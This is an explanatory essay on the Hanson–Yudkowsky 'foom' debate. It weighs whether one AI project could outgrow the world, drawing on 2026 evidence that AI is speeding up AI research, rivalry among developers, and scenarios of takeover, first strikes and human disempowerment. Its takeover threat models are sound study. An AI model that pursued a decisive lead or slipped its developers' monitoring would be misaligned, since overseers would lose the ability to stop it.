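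The genome argument only loosely limits the brain's starting instructions. The human genome holds roughly 770 megabytes, and even a small part of that could describe many specialized modules. Byrnes also says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories disagree, so the scientific consensus mentioned in the test Hanson endorsed does not exist. One critic thought it odd to look for something simpler than a language model in an organ as messy as the brain. Another calculated that storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card.

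Hanson explains the human advantage differently. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and fine movement were enough for people to build up knowledge over generations. A reader of Yudkowsky's post cited supporting evidence from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, in which three-year-olds do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most kinds of mental test and clearly better only at social learning. This explanation weakens the argument that rockets show how powerful an individual human brain is, because no individual invented rockets from nothing. The explanation is less reassuring about machines, because they can already read most of what people have written down.

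The record of AI architectures is also mixed. Byrnes notes that transformers, the design behind most language models, improve with computing power along a different curve from an older type of network. One of his readers replied that several newer designs have matched transformers without clearly beating them, as Hanson would expect from his experience. Both points can be true if good architectures are rare but perform about equally well. In that case, the discovery Byrnes expects is still possible, but this doesn't make it likely soon.

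To explain why nobody has found the core yet, Byrnes compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. The comparison shows that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it doesn't show that the core exists.

### Hanson's centuries

In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) explains his method. He asked researchers with twenty years' experience what share of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. His own answer was 5% to 10%. At the same pace, a field that had covered 10% would need another 180 years, and one that had covered 5% would need another 380.

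Hanson kept adding answers until September 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, which implies nearly 2,000 more years, although he had noticed progress speeding up. A researcher who works on explanations that people can understand said less than 0.5%. Computers had passed people twenty years earlier in one field, solving problems with many constraints.

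One strength of the method is that it asks experts about work they know instead of a distant event. But it assumes steady progress, and the result changes drastically if progress speeds up. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years while its rate of progress doubles every decade, it needs only about 39 more years, compared with 380 at a steady rate.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* found that the choice of experts matters too. Counting from 2020, the roughly 15 answers Hanson collected implied a median of 372 years to human-level AI, while a larger 2016 survey implied 36 years. In the larger survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. Hanson suggested looking only at people with at least twenty years in their field, as he had done. That raised the larger survey's figure to 142 years, but only eight people qualified. Veterans may have a better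 sense of the obstacles, or their average may include slow early decades that are no longer a good guide to current progress.

In September 2019, Hanson still told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. That now looks much too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Patel (2026) introduces a debate between two forecasters in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil, the more cautious speaker, has a median date of 2040 for full automation and expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. The other speaker, Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027. These are forecasts too, and machines have not yet matched people at everything,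 but very little of the evidence now suggests that this will take centuries.

A wrong date for human-level AI does not by itself refute Hanson's doubts about foom. The date depends on how fast AI improves across the world, while foom requires one project to improve far faster than everyone else combined. If many developers use the same general method, human-level AI could arrive early without any of them taking control.

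The two forecasts are partly linked, though. Hanson expected slow progress and doubted foom partly because he thought broad ability would take thousands of separate improvements. The success of language models weakens that premise, so his case against foom now depends more on whether rivals can keep up with the leader.

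## Can one project outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson accepts that smarter machines could greatly speed up the world economy. In a summary of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. But he doubts that growth could be so uneven that one small project overtakes everyone else combined.

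### Why outsiders would grow too

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI project that reaches a "crossover," after which the system improves mainly through its own work, and later matches the intellectual ability of all humanity. He thought this would more likely take minutes to a few years than decades. He expected the first project to end up in control unless the main projects had joined forces beforehand.

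Hanson asked what would let one small project outgrow the rest of the world, which is already trying hard to innovate. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but outsiders benefit from this too. A project could keep its gains secret to stop others from building on them, but then it could not sell them and would have less money to grow. Hanson also thought that most progress in software came from cheaper hardware, which rivals can buy too. He also doubted that a team could pull ahead by specializing in innovation itself, because he expected little useful new theory on that subject.

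Hanson's story of the blacksmith who forges an industry makes the same point. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places, so no single workshop could have kept it to itself. Hanson allowed one possible exception, the brain emulation or "em," a computer copy of a particular human brain. An em that almost works is not much use, so the first team to get one fully working might gain a lot at once.

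A short calculation, which is not Hanson's, shows how big an advantage foom requires. Suppose a project starts with a share 1/N of the world's capability and grows at a steady rate g, while everyone else grows at rate w. It draws level with the rest of the world after a time of about:

t = ln(N) / (g − w)

For a project that starts with one part in 100,000, ln(N) is about 11.5. To match the rest of the world in size within a year, it has to double relative to everyone else about every 22 days.

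Rivals can benefit from the project's innovations by copying them, buying them, reading what it publishes or hiring its staff. These spillovers shrink the difference between g and w. Suppose the project doubles every 22 days, and outsiders grow only by picking up its innovations. If they grow half as fast as the project, they double every 44 days and the project needs two years to catch up with them. If they grow nine-tenths as fast, it needs ten years, even though both are growing very fast.

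The calculation assumes a constant advantage, so a project whose advantage increases as it grows would catch up sooner. A company that starts with a fifth of the world's AI capability needs to double only twice relative to the rest, while the tiny project needs nearly 17 doublings. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a small team like the Omegas than against a giant developer.

In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who expects AI to disempower humanity, Hanson said that growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. Shapira replied that a new idea could spread through a single huge AI in under a millisecond. That would remove an obstacle that slows down every large organization, but the AI would still need ideas from outside. A secretive project could get many of those by reading what everyone else publishes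 while publishing nothing itself. Hanson's 2014 argument gives too little weight to this advantage, although the project would still lose sales because of its secrecy.

### Large steps and small ones

A team could also get ahead through one enormous discovery. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for this. His most concrete evidence was citation counts for research papers. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total, in much the same pattern in every field. He also mentioned a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps in speed and efficiency made up only a small part of the overall gain.

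Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which is a poor guide to how much a discovery could improve a machine. The locomotives are a better comparison. Still, both examples show what usually happens, and foom needs to happen only once. Yudkowsky prefers to compare foom to the atomic bomb, which had no weaker predecessor that did part of the damage.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to appear before AI that is great at it. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

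Hanson was right that AI systems would be mediocre at improving themselves before they were good at it. They already do a good deal of AI research, though not all of it, and their developers have had time to notice this.

### AI that does AI research

The main reply to Hanson is that automating AI research and development could turn a short lead into a decisive one. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. A developer that automated their work could add the equivalent of millions more people by copying the system. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage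 is less informative than the rise.

Suppose a rival always stays six months behind the leader. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The rival will still reach the leader's current level six months later, unless the leader uses that time to stop it.

The best evidence that research has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly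 80% of the current acceleration. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at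 about twelve times.

These figures show how much AI already helps and how much of the extra labor is wasted. In the same simple model, a thousandfold increase in labor would make the search for better methods only about 32 times as fast. Work that AI can't speed up sets a further limit. If a tenth of the original research time is spent waiting for long training runs, for example, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however many AI researchers work on it.

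Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress could not have doubled if the most pessimistic economists were right about such bottlenecks. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. But he still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

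A second measurement, pretraining loss, looks more dramatic. It is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to be useful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

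This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The acceleration also doesn't show up in two broader indexes of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

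The fall in loss may also have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. If so, much of the jump came from OpenAI catching up with its own plans, and AI need not have caused it.

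The evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, probably by a lot. It does not show any developer growing nearly as fast as the one in Tegmark's story. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the skeptics as holding that people who expect superintelligence soon may be wrong about speed and scale but right about the direction. He is sympathetic to the skeptics but admits that none of their arguments is decisive.

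### Rivals and secrets in 2026

The Omegas had no competitors, but the leading AI developers of 2026 keep overtaking one another. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index. On this index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue).

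Which AI leads can also depend on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. This matters for foom because software engineering is more useful than mathematics for building the next AI.

Even the acceleration seems to have moved from one company to another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was benefiting from the same kind of training a year later. If that is right, METR has credited AI researchers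 with some of the gains from an older technique. Anthropic's catching up would also be a clear case of a large innovation reaching a rival before its inventor could turn it into a lasting lead.

Smaller developers are not far behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Stewart (2026) reports in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

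Money is another obstacle for a small secret team. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. To stay in front, a developer has to keep raising and earning huge sums, which is hard to do in secret. Anthropic, for example, told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

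All of this favors Hanson, but the public rankings only cover models that outsiders can test, and developers also have stronger, unreleased ones. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models makes its acceleration easier to see. He also quotes an estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A company can therefore sell one model to pay for its computers and keep a better one for research, which avoids much of the disadvantage Hanson expected from secrecy.

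Developers also try to prevent spillovers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." This supports Hanson's view that rivals could make good use of such knowledge, but it also shows a leader trying to withhold it. Outsiders can tell that the released models are close together, but not how far ahead the best unreleased one is.

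### Would a world of rivals last?

Even if no developer breaks away at first, the rivals might not stay in balance. Tegmark feared both a slow drift toward a single ruling AI and a sudden first strike.

A small growth advantage could be enough over millennia. A developer with a fifth of the world's power would match everyone else combined after doubling twice relative to them, which would take about 140 years if it grew one percentage point a year faster. But it would have to keep that advantage the whole time. Hanson noted in the 2024 debate that civilizations have risen and fallen, and that parts of the world that grow unusually fast have tended to decline later.

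A first strike could come much sooner. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A government might attack because it expected a rival to pull ahead, even if that expectation was wrong. Hanson's doubts about foom would prevent such a war only if the governments shared them.

Hanson assumes that in a world of many powers, the others can limit the damage that any one of them does. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias review called this a huge assumption. According to the commenter, the other AIs must be able to block every weapon that one AI could use to destroy everything. If they can't block a weapon, they must have it too and reliably detect and answer an attack, and none of the AIs can ever choose mutual destruction.

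Recent evidence from computer security shows why defense may be difficult. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had already written, so it could exploit them before the fixes reached users.

Defenders can use AI too, and Williams notes that it has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software this year. Defenders can also repair software after an attack, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. So the balance between attack and defense varies by technology, and Hanson's assumption could fail even if most defenses hold.

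Shapira raised a different problem in the debate, which is that AIs could keep one another in check while people lost their place in the economy. Human economies grow together because people have something to offer one another and care somewhat about one another. Horses stopped sharing in that growth once people no longer needed them for transport. Hanson answered that people and AIs should share legal, financial and political systems, so that powerful AIs would have ties to humans and less reason to get rid of them. This could help while both sides benefit, but it depends on the stronger side continuing to respect the arrangement.

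### What Hanson would watch for

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that the probability of foom was not zero but that many people overestimated it. In the debate with Shapira he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, because it required seven things to go wrong together. Like the conditions in his review, these are not independent. Shapira pointed out that a system that improves very rapidly is also harder to monitor and stop, so the true probability could be much higher than the product of seven separate chances.

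Hanson expects some warning. He told Shapira that he mainly watches how fast AI takes over jobs, and that he would look more closely if the pace rose well above its past trend. He thought an acceleration would build over roughly five years rather than a weekend.

National employment figures are a sensible way to detect a change in the whole economy, but a poor way to notice one developer pulling ahead. Only thousands of people do the research that matters most for foom, so a company could automate nearly all of it without visibly affecting those figures. Anyone who wanted an early warning would need regular access to the developers' internal models and research records.
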